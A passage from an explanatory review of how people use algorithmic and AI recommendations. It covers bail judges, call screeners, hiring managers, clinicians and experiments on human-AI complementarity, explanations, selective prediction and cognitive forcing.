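| Curved trend instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |

Most judges do worse than the algorithm in every row, but the comparison with chance is much less certain. It depends on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If both misconduct rates are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Yet about 42% of the detained defendants had the highest risk score, and 29% of the released defendants with that score committed misconduct, so the 14.7% estimate may be too low.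 If it were 1.2 points higher, the average judge would do no worse than chance.

It is also less certain that some judges beat the algorithm than the headline figure suggests. The 10% who did so amount to about six of the 62 judges. The estimate that 90% did worse has a standard error of 6.1 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from about 78% to all of the judges doing worse. Angelova and colleagues also built a more sophisticated algorithm from the same inputs, and it would have outperformed 95% of the judges.

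### What the better judges had in common

Individual judges' results were too imprecise to identify the 10% who beat the algorithm, which would also make it hard to grant override rights by skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore classed judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and the rest as high-skill. The high-skill group is broader than that 10% and may include some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. Its misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above. The true gap between the groups is probably smaller, because sorting judges by their results puts some in the high-skill group through good luck and some in the low-skill group through bad luck.

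The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and released similar shares of defendants at each level of risk. Both became stricter about equally when the recommendation changed from release to detention. Angelova and colleagues also compared how the groups treated 12 facts that the algorithm uses, such as age, earlier arrests and probation status, and found no statistically significant differences.

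Years of experience did not predict skill, nor did a judge's sex, race, political party, law degree or time as a prosecutor. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this result was no longer statistically significant after accounting for the other characteristics. Testing eight characteristics gives about a one in three chance that at least one will appear significant by accident.

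If the groups used the algorithm's facts in the same way, something else must explain the difference between them. To find it, the researchers trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from those facts alone. The models capture the judges' usual habits but not the exceptions they make for particular defendants. The two groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rate if each had followed its own model. Making exceptions lowered the rate for the high-skill judges and raised it for the low-skill judges.

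Angelova and colleagues conclude that the better judges made good use of private information. The report contained facts that the algorithm ignored, and the groups weighed some of them differently. The table shows how much each fact changed a defendant's chance of release, in percentage points, compared with otherwise similar defendants who had the same risk score.

| Fact in the report | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges | Does it predict misconduct? |
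|---|---|---|---|
| Address in another state | −3.3 | −9.1 | Not strongly |
| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 | Not strongly |
| Charge of violence against an adult | −4.4 | −2.0 | Yes |
| Aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness | −0.5 | +2.3 | Yes |

The low-skill judges gave more weight to facts that are weak predictors of risk and less weight to facts that predict it better. All these differences are statistically significant except the one for telephone numbers.

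Low-skill judges also reacted more to shocking cases. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while out on release. The case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had granted the release. Yet over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower, while high-skill judges' was 0.2 points higher. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the low-skill judges' release rate falling by about 12 points in the second shift and then recovering. Across all judges, the extra detentions fell mainly on people with low risk scores and did not detectably lower the misconduct rate.

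The low-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the high-skill judges, although the report didn't include what a defendant could afford. The high-skill judges more often required supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim.

Twenty-eight of the judges also rated, in a survey, how important 19 factors are when they decide whether to set money bail. High-skill judges were 16 percentage points more likely to give above-median importance to factors such as mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and 19 percentage points less likely to do so for race and sex. The two groups gave similar ratings to the facts the algorithm uses.

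### How far the explanation holds

The evidence that judges differ in skill is stronger than the evidence about why they do. Angelova and colleagues call their findings on the causes "suggestive", with good reason. The judges in this court usually decide from the written report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes, so they have little private information beyond what the report contains. But even with nine facts from the report added, the researchers' model of the low-skill judges accounted for only 1.0 of the 3.5 points by which those judges fell short of the algorithm. Without those facts, it accounted for 0.7.

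The other 2.5 points could come from details that the researchers didn't code, such as the exact description of a charge, or from inconsistency. A judge who treats similar defendants differently from one day to the next, for example because she is reacting to a shocking case, will do worse than a model of her own habits, even if she has no private information. Some of the better judges' advantage may come from making fewer arbitrary exceptions, though that alone can't explain how they beat the algorithm.

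Good judges may also be preventing misconduct rather than predicting it. If drug treatment or supervision makes a defendant less likely to offend, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate than the algorithm even if both release the same people. The study did not assign release conditions at random, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the judges' predictions and how much from the conditions they set.

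The survey covered only 28 people, so one or two different answers could change the result. A judge who says that race doesn't matter to her may also just be more guarded than one who says that it does.

Another objection is that some judges had aims other than a low misconduct rate. A judge who mostly fears violent crime might accept more missed court dates, and so look unskilled when she only had different priorities. But when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent arrests, 94% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, more than 90% of the judges they had classed as low-skill still did worse.

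Among defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of all judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm. The more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps, so the results don't suggest that low-skill judges gave up accuracy for racial fairness.

These replies can't cover every motive. As Albright found in Kentucky, a judge may decide partly to avoid blame. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) also examines judges' concerns about the legitimacy of risk scores. Angelova and colleagues accept that if a judge pursues an aim the law doesn't allow, her results still show that she did worse at her legal task, but not that she predicts badly. In sentencing, judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, so the same method could make a judge who pursues a lawful aim look unskilled.

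### Call screeners and hiring managers

Child welfare hotline workers who screened calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, resisted some wrong risk scores. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 when deciding which calls to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed a period when a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so the displayed score was sometimes too high or too low, usually by a small amount. The researchers later calculated the score that the tool should have displayed.

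When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This evidence is independent of the tool and supports the workers' choices, though nobody knows what investigating the calls they turned away would have found.

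Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They noticeably reduced investigations only at the top of the scale, where the tool labelled some calls as mandatory to investigate and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They investigated 66% of all calls with that label and 57% of those labelled by mistake.

The workers could read the correct records in the county's database and hear the caller's account, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this information and the workers' experience both helped, but could not test either explanation. They also suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, so the workers seem to have compensated for errors without knowing the cause. A worker could do this by forming her own view from the records, even if she was not good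 at detecting faulty scores.

Among hiring managers, unlike the judges, frequent overrides were associated with worse decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that began using a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

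To measure overrides, Hoffman and colleagues counted every pair in which a manager hired the lower-rated applicant and passed over the higher-rated one:

exception rate = number of such pairs ÷ largest number possible for that group of applicants

Suppose a manager has two jobs to fill, three green applicants and two yellow ones. If she hires one of each colour, she has chosen one yellow applicant over two green ones, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellow applicants would have made six, the maximum, so her exception rate is two out of six, or 33%. Dividing by the maximum makes it easier to compare managers who had few green applicants with those who had many.

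The average exception rate was 22%. Managers who made exceptions at higher rates hired people who left sooner, even compared with managers at the same location. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something important about an applicant, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes. In the firms that recorded output per hour, they found no sign that managers were giving up long service for higher output.

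The study's main weakness is that its data don't record who turned down an offer, only who was hired. A manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green one has refused will wrongly appear to have made an exception. The study also doesn't show whether particular managers chose better than the test would have. A manager who makes many exceptions may be right about several of them, so an override rate can't identify the best managers, even where frequent overriders do worse on average.

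### Which traits predict good use of AI

Skill at a task only partly predicts how well someone will use AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) estimated 667 people's ability alone and with a language model, adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. They used the ChatBench data, which Kong and colleagues also analysed.

The correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with AI was 0.34. Most people answered only three questions alone, which makes individual ability hard to measure. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64. Even then, at least 38% of the variation in people's ability with AI was unrelated to their ability alone.

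One helpful trait was theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what someone else knows and intends. Users show it when they consider what the language model is likely to know and supply what it lacks. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate users' messages for signs of theory of mind. People with higher ratings did better when working with AI, but not clearly better when working alone. Each person also tended to get better responses on questions where their messages showed more theory of mind than usual.

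These ratings correlated only weakly (0.22) with the part of collaborative ability that is unrelated to solo ability. The study was also observational, and someone who writes a clear and complete message may get a better response without having thought about what the language model knows. Writing good messages also does little to help a judge who receives a fixed score.

Riedl and Weidmann studied that kind of one-way advice by reanalysing the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, which involved 1,621 people. Participants differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI system as in how good their judgement was. This makes it hard to tell who uses AI well, because someone who defers readily will look skilled with an accurate system and unskilled with a poor one. The judges, too, worked with only one algorithm, so their ranking might change with another.

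In other studies, personality mostly predicts how much people use AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), more confident people and those who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, handed fewer answers over to the AI and did better when working without it. Trust in AI predicted neither. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found no link between need for cognition and how often people used AI, but people with a more favourable attitude to AI used it more. Neither result shows who can judge when to use it.

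### Three abilities, and whether people can learn them

Using a recommendation well draws on three separate abilities: knowing how accurate one's own judgement is, recognising when the system is likely to be wrong, and having relevant information the system lacks.

Suppose an algorithm gives a defendant in a drug case the highest risk score. If the judge knows that she predicts badly in drug cases, she has a reason to follow the score. If she notices that it counts the same arrest twice, she has a reason to think it is too high, even if she has no opinion about the defendant. If she learns that he has just begun drug treatment, she has evidence the score doesn't account for. These are separate skills, and she could be good at one and poor at the others.

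The bail study mainly concerns private information and did not measure how confident judges were. The call screeners may have recognised some faulty scores, but their access to the records could also explain their success. Most experiments that isolate the other two abilities used online volunteers. Among those volunteers, people who knew their own ability gained more from a system's help.

Among these skills, knowing one's own accuracy has the most direct evidence from training studies, but the results conflict. Ma and colleagues used feedback on 20 practice cases to bring people's confidence closer to their actual accuracy, while Cau and Spano found no improvement with similar feedback. Even where confidence became more accurate, it was unclear whether people got better at choosing which recommendations to follow.

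People can learn to recognise a system's errors if the errors follow a simple pattern and feedback is immediate. Most of Li and Steyvers's participants learned to discount an overconfident system within 50 trials, though many never learned to read a reversed confidence signal. Professional work rarely provides such feedback, and a 20-hour course did not fully protect doctors from planted errors.

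Teaching people to use private information is the least tested approach. Angelova and colleagues propose instructing judges to ignore race and to consider a defendant's finances before setting money bail, but did not test this. Ignoring irrelevant facts may be easier to teach than finding relevant ones. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Satopää and colleagues on a large forecasting tournament, in which efforts to improve forecasts worked mainly by reducing noise rather than adding information.

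Another suggestion is to give judges regular feedback on released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. This could show judges which warning signs they had missed, but not which people they had detained needlessly.

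## When a person and a system together beat the better of the two

A system can make a person more accurate even when the system alone would do better than the two together. The radiologist in the earlier example gets 70 of 100 scans right alone, and 75 if she accepts a random half of the system's recommendations on the scans where they disagree, but the system alone gets 80. Researchers call it augmentation when a person does better with the system than alone, and complementarity, or synergy, when the two together do better than either alone.

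Augmentation, meaning that a person decides better with the system than without it, is the natural standard where the law requires a person to decide, as in bail. If the system could decide alone, keeping a person in charge lowers accuracy unless the person and the system together are at least as accurate as the system alone.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, calculate how much complementarity is possible by choosing between the person's answer and the system's:

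opportunity = share of cases where only the person is right

risk = share of cases where only the system is right

largest possible gain over the better of the two = the smaller of opportunity and risk

On the 100 scans, the opportunity is 12% and the risk is 22%. The number of correct answers can therefore rise by at most 12, from 80 to 92.

### Why calibration is not enough

A person and a system may gain nothing by working together, even if both are perfectly calibrated. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider two or more agents, human or artificial, who each give a calibrated probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns these probabilities into one answer, for example by averaging them or by following the most confident agent. A strategy is reliable if it is at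 least as accurate as the least accurate agent on every possible set of cases.

Peng and colleagues prove that a reliable strategy must always follow the same agent, except when another agent is completely certain. (If the agent it follows gives exactly 50%, the strategy can choose either answer, but it must choose the same one every time.) Any other strategy does worse than every agent on some set of cases. The table shows such a set for the strategy of following whichever agent is more confident.

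| Scans | Radiologist's probability of cancer | System's probability of cancer | Cancer? | More confident agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 40% | No | Wrong |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | Yes | Right |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | Yes | Right |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | No | Wrong |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | Yes | Right |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | Yes | Right |

The radiologist is calibrated. She gives a cancer probability of 80% to 15 scans, 12 of which show cancer, 40% to 5 scans, 2 of which do, and 100% to 14 scans, all of which do. The system has the same counts. Each gets 29 of the 34 scans right alone, but following whichever is more confident gets only 28 right. That rule is wrong on the six scans where one gives 80% and the other 40%, because none of them shows cancer. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60% on those scans, so it gets them wrong too.

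No one could see the problem from either agent's record alone. The radiologist's estimate of 80% is correct on average over 15 scans, but not for the three where the system's estimate is 40%. Someone who had learned what these two estimates mean together would get all 34 scans right.

The general proof builds cases in the same way. If a strategy doesn't always follow the same agent, then for each agent, some combination of probabilities makes the strategy overrule that agent. Peng and colleagues construct a set of cases where overruling the agent is a mistake, then add easy cases until every agent's probabilities are calibrated. On this set, the strategy does worse than the agent it overrules and no better than the others. The first three rows of the table are the set for the system, and the last three are the set for the radiologist. When the sets are combined, the strategy does worse than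 every agent.

Complete certainty is an exception because a calibrated agent who gives a probability of 100% is always right, even when the others disagree. One agent could therefore make the decisions while another overrides only those it is certain are wrong. A probability of 95% is not enough, because it may be far too high in the cases where the agents disagree. People can rarely use this exception safely, since many who feel certain are overconfident.

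The theorem covers only yes-or-no questions and measures performance by the share of right answers. With other measures, a guarantee may be possible. If two agents put a healthy patient's chance of being ill at 80% and 40%, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. Averaging their estimates gives 60%, which has a squared error of 0.36. The squared error of the averaged estimate is never larger than that of the worst agent. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that sensible strategies usually fail.

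To reliably do better than the better agent alone, a decision maker needs to know how the two agents' errors are related. The theorem doesn't apply to the log-odds rule for separate evidence because that rule assumes the two judgements are independent. A radiologist who reads the same X-ray as the system can't assume this. She has to learn how often the system is right when its recommendation differs from her judgement, and she can't work that out from her own calibration and the system's.

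### What the experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the system alone, and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in average performance divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

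| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, when choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, when the system was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

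On average, systems helped people, but a person and a system together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did significantly better at creating text or images than at choosing between options. However, only 34 results concerned creation, too few to show that the combination beats the better of the two on such tasks.

Whether the person or the system was better alone made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks, with a system that was 73% accurate on each. People judging hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the system, which was still less accurate than the system alone. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the system, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task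 are also better at judging when to trust the system.

Reluctance to change one's mind could explain part of the pattern. Someone who keeps most of her own answers will be about as accurate as she is alone, and so far less accurate than a much better system. But reluctance can't explain how a person using a system could be more accurate than either one alone, so the people classifying birds must have had some sense of which recommendations to accept.

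Showing explanations or the system's confidence made no significant difference on average. The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team. Comparing a team with the better of the two is also slightly unfair to the team, because when a person and a system are about equally good, luck helps decide which one scores higher in an experiment, and the team has to beat that higher score.

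### Whether people had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this picture is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to rely on the system. They re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 gave feedback on the right answers.

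Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. The intervals in the table are credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model.

| Experimental conditions | Results | Hedges' g against the better of the two | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
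| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Across all the studies, the estimated advantage of feedback was 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69), which Berger and colleagues call tentative. The advantage was larger among studies with explanations, at 0.60 (0 to 0.94), and there was no sign of it among studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the right answers. For instance, someone who sees that the system keeps citing an irrelevant feature when it is wrong can learn to distrust recommendations that cite that feature.

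This fits the theorem, because a person would learn from feedback how her errors relate to the system's. But the evidence is thin. Even with both feedback and explanations, the interval includes zero, and those 24 results come from at most ten studies. No study varied feedback at random, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. However, the direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics one at a time.

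In three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to side with a better system over time only if they had informative signals to go on. Learning to defer to a better system reduces how far the person and system together fall short of the system alone, but to beat the system, the person also has to learn when not to defer.

### As systems improve

The newest experiments in the meta-analysis date from mid-2023, and systems now outperform people on many more tasks. This makes complementarity harder to achieve, because a person can improve on a system's accuracy only by correcting its errors. If the system is right in 95% of cases, a person can correct at most 5 in 100.

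Those cases also become harder to identify. Suppose a radiologist is suspicious of 80% of the system's errors and 10% of its correct readings, and overrides it each time.

| System alone, out of 100 | Errors she corrects | Correct readings she overturns | Right together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 8 | 88 |
| 90 | 8 | 9 | 89 |
| 95 | 4 | 9.5 | 89.5 |
| 99 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 89.9 |

She is equally good at spotting errors in every row, but her overrides do more harm than good once the system is more than about 89% accurate. To avoid lowering the accuracy of the 99% system, she could wrongly suspect at most 0.8% of its correct readings.

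Several recent studies compare people assisted by an AI system with the system alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from a system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed diseases of the larynx before and after seeing an AI model's output. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases, some of them with a language model that compared its assessment with theirs.

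Shi and colleagues tested 416 online workers on 3,957 questions on topics such as facts, bias and whether an AI system had behaved deceptively. They took the most common answer among three workers. Some workers saw three possible answers from the language model Sonnet, while others worked through subtasks that another model, Gemini, had mostly filled in.

| Task | People alone | System alone | People with the system |
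|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Larynx (*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*) | 50% | 67% | 57% |
| Diagnosis (*From Tool to Teammate*) | 75% | 90% | 82% or 85% |
| Checking AI, with Sonnet (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Checking AI, with Gemini (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% |

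The two assisted-diagnosis figures are for clinicians who answered before and after seeing the model's opinion, and neither differed significantly from the model's 90%. Only the workers with Gemini scored higher than both the person alone and the system alone, by about one point.

The dermatology study shows that people can judge recommendations fairly well and still do worse than the system. When only the system was right, physicians adopted its answer 64.3% of the time, and when only they were right, they kept their own 64.6% of the time. Those rates add up to 129%, above the 100% that random acceptance would give. But the system was right in 171 of these disagreements and the physicians in 48. When physicians didn't follow the system in these cases, they were right 31 times and wrong 61 times.

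The system's remaining errors could also look convincing. When physicians were right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the system's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did. With GPT-5 in place of Llama, the system got 93.0% right on a larger set of questions from the same collection, so physicians could raise accuracy there by at most 7 points.

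Reviews of language models in medicine reach similar conclusions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using a model did not consistently beat the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial on patient care in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

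Complementarity still seems possible when the person and the system are close in skill. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), senior radiologists scored 51.1 alone and 55.0 with a system that scored 52.9 alone. The score is macro-F1, which combines the share of mammograms in each category that a reader finds with the share of her assignments to that category that are correct. Mid-level radiologists rose from 46.1 to 56.4 with the system, which put them above the seniors who also used it. The study had only six radiologists, so chance could explain much of both results.

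#### Finding the cases where people can help

In Shi and colleagues' study, workers were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. That gain probably overstates what people can add. The researchers kept only tasks on which models scored below 70%, and rejected many others because models were already close to perfect. Some of the workers' right answers must also have been lucky guesses, since random guessing on yes-or-no questions would be right on half of the system's errors.

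The researchers also tried having software choose between the workers' and models' existing answers, mostly by comparing their confidence. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources, even the best-performing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better source alone.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that combining people's answers with those of the language model GPT-5-mini barely improved on the model alone. The model got 68.9% of questions right and people got 49.9%, but people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The best rule for combining their answers reached 69.3%, a gain of about 4 questions in 952. On questions about deception, confidence did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. People still had something to contribute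 on those questions, since they noticed signs of manipulation and everyday fraud, while the model was better at detecting technical threats.

Seeing a system's answers may also remove the independent judgement that makes people useful. In Shi and colleagues' study, unassisted workers were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while workers who saw its suggestions were right on 20.6%. This reduced the share of all questions on which workers could improve on Sonnet from 12.7% to about 7%. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, workers' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when they saw its suggestions, although overall accuracy rose. These comparisons were not a randomised test of assistance, and on two of the eight datasets the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping the workers.

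A few people may do better with a system than either would alone, even when most don't. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people forecast real events in teams of three, some with a language model. The score is the average squared error multiplied by 100, so lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 25. People without a model scored 14.7, and the models alone averaged 5.5.

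Ming sorted the 42 people who had a model by how they used it. The 24 who mostly adopted its answers scored 10.4 (lower is better). Nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than answering 50% every time. The other nine explored what might change the outcome and used the model for the data. They scored 3.8, better than any of the four models alone. But Ming defined these groups after seeing how people worked, and the nine people in the best-scoring group could have come from as few as three teams.

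## Designing human-AI teams for calibrated reliance

An organisation that introduces a decision-support system has to choose what the system displays, when it displays it, and which cases a person decides. Any of these choices can change how many recommendations people accept without making them better at judging which ones to accept. For example, a warning that only makes people more sceptical can lead them to accept fewer wrong recommendations but still lower their accuracy, because they also reject more correct ones.

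### What to show

Designers often add an explanation to a recommendation, hoping people will notice when the reasoning is bad. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this in three experiments with university students.

In the first, 27 students worked out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They gave an answer, saw the system's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a short text from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the system's answer. They could revise their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the system's answer, but the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). Average confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the system's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

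The second experiment gave similar puzzles to 100 students in five groups. The group that worked alone got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw an AI system's answers got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and adding information to the answers made no statistically significant difference. The group that also saw the system's probability for each option did best, and it corrected 37.5% of the system's errors. The group that also saw a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2%, though this difference could be due to chance.

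The third experiment used logic questions from a law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and produced a very different result. As in the second experiment, the researchers chose ten questions so that the system was right on six and wrong on four.

| Shown with the system's answer | Students agreed when it was right | Students corrected it when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
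| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations were the only group to beat the system's 60% accuracy. They agreed with the system more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong, so they had become better at judging when to follow it. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

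Each group had only 20 students, and the correction rates come from four questions. No group answered the logic questions without a system, so the experiment can't show whether students with explanations did better than they would have alone. Besides their subject, the tasks differed in how the systems assigned probabilities. The system's probabilities for the visual puzzles were often spread over several options, while ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which would have made its probabilities less useful.

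The contrast may arise because some explanations are easier to check than others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A reader can test a written argument step by step, but checking a claim about a visual pattern may take as much work as finding the pattern. This would also fit the maze example, where anyone can trace the highlighted path. Designers can therefore test whether a proposed explanation makes wrong recommendations easier to detect. Users' ratings are a poor substitute for that test, since the explanations in the first experiment raised only confidence.

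### When to show it

Some designers propose hiding a recommendation that is likely to be wrong and telling the person to decide alone. Computer scientists call this selective prediction. They usually evaluate it by simulation, assuming that a person who receives no prediction decides as they would if the system didn't exist.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient may have any combination of them, and each is treated differently. The clinicians first treated three written cases without the system, then six with it. The system showed a randomly chosen half of the clinicians a score for every cause.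 For the rest, it replaced the scores likely to do harm with the message "the model defers to you".

The table covers only the decisions for which the system's score was one that the researchers would withhold.

| | Correct decisions | Patients who needed a treatment and didn't get it | Patients who got a treatment they didn't need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
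| Scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores removed nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Accuracy recovered by 5 of the 12 points, and the remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that in this condition, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

The clinicians seem to have taken a withheld score as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though each had to confirm, before seeing any withheld scores, that the system might or might not have predicted the disease in such cases. The displayed scores may instead have drawn their attention to the other causes. When the system withheld scores, the rate of missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, compared with 2 points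 among the 78 who had. The second group may have learned from experience what a withheld score means, but they were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference between the groups for significance.

The experiment favored selective prediction because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, so 89% of the hidden scores were wrong. A working system would have to identify likely errors without the diagnoses, probably from its own uncertainty, and hiding uncertain scores discards information. If 10% of patients have a disease and the system puts one patient's chance at 45%, the score is uncertain but still a strong warning, which a doctor would miss if the system showed only that it had deferred.

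#### Asking for a first judgement

Another option is to show every recommendation, but only after the person has committed to an answer, so that she forms her own view before seeing the system's. The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues suggested, however, that this may bring people's overall reliance closer to the right level without making them better at choosing which recommendations to accept.

The diagnosis trial in *From Tool to Teammate* compared the two orders directly. Clinicians who saw the language model's opinion first scored 3 points higher overall than those who answered first, but the difference was not significant. They scored a significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would affect a patient. They also took about a minute less per case, though this difference was significant only in an analysis that excluded participants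 who had ignored the instructions. Asking users to answer first can therefore lead to worse decisions when the system is better than they are, because some will stick to their first answer.

In the trial, clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the language model along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. If a system's opinion is influenced by the person's answer, the two will agree more often, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that the answer is right. The simplest remedy is to withhold the person's answer from the system until it has produced its own.

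#### Making people think

Asking for a first answer is one of several techniques called cognitive forcing, which interrupt a quick judgement to make people reason more carefully. The techniques come from fields such as medicine, where doctors may have to complete a checklist or pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to decision support in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated system suggested replacements and gave reasons.

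Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with or without a statement of the system's confidence. The others faced one of three obstacles: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the system was processing the image. The obstacles significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so these designs may help people who are least inclined to check the least.

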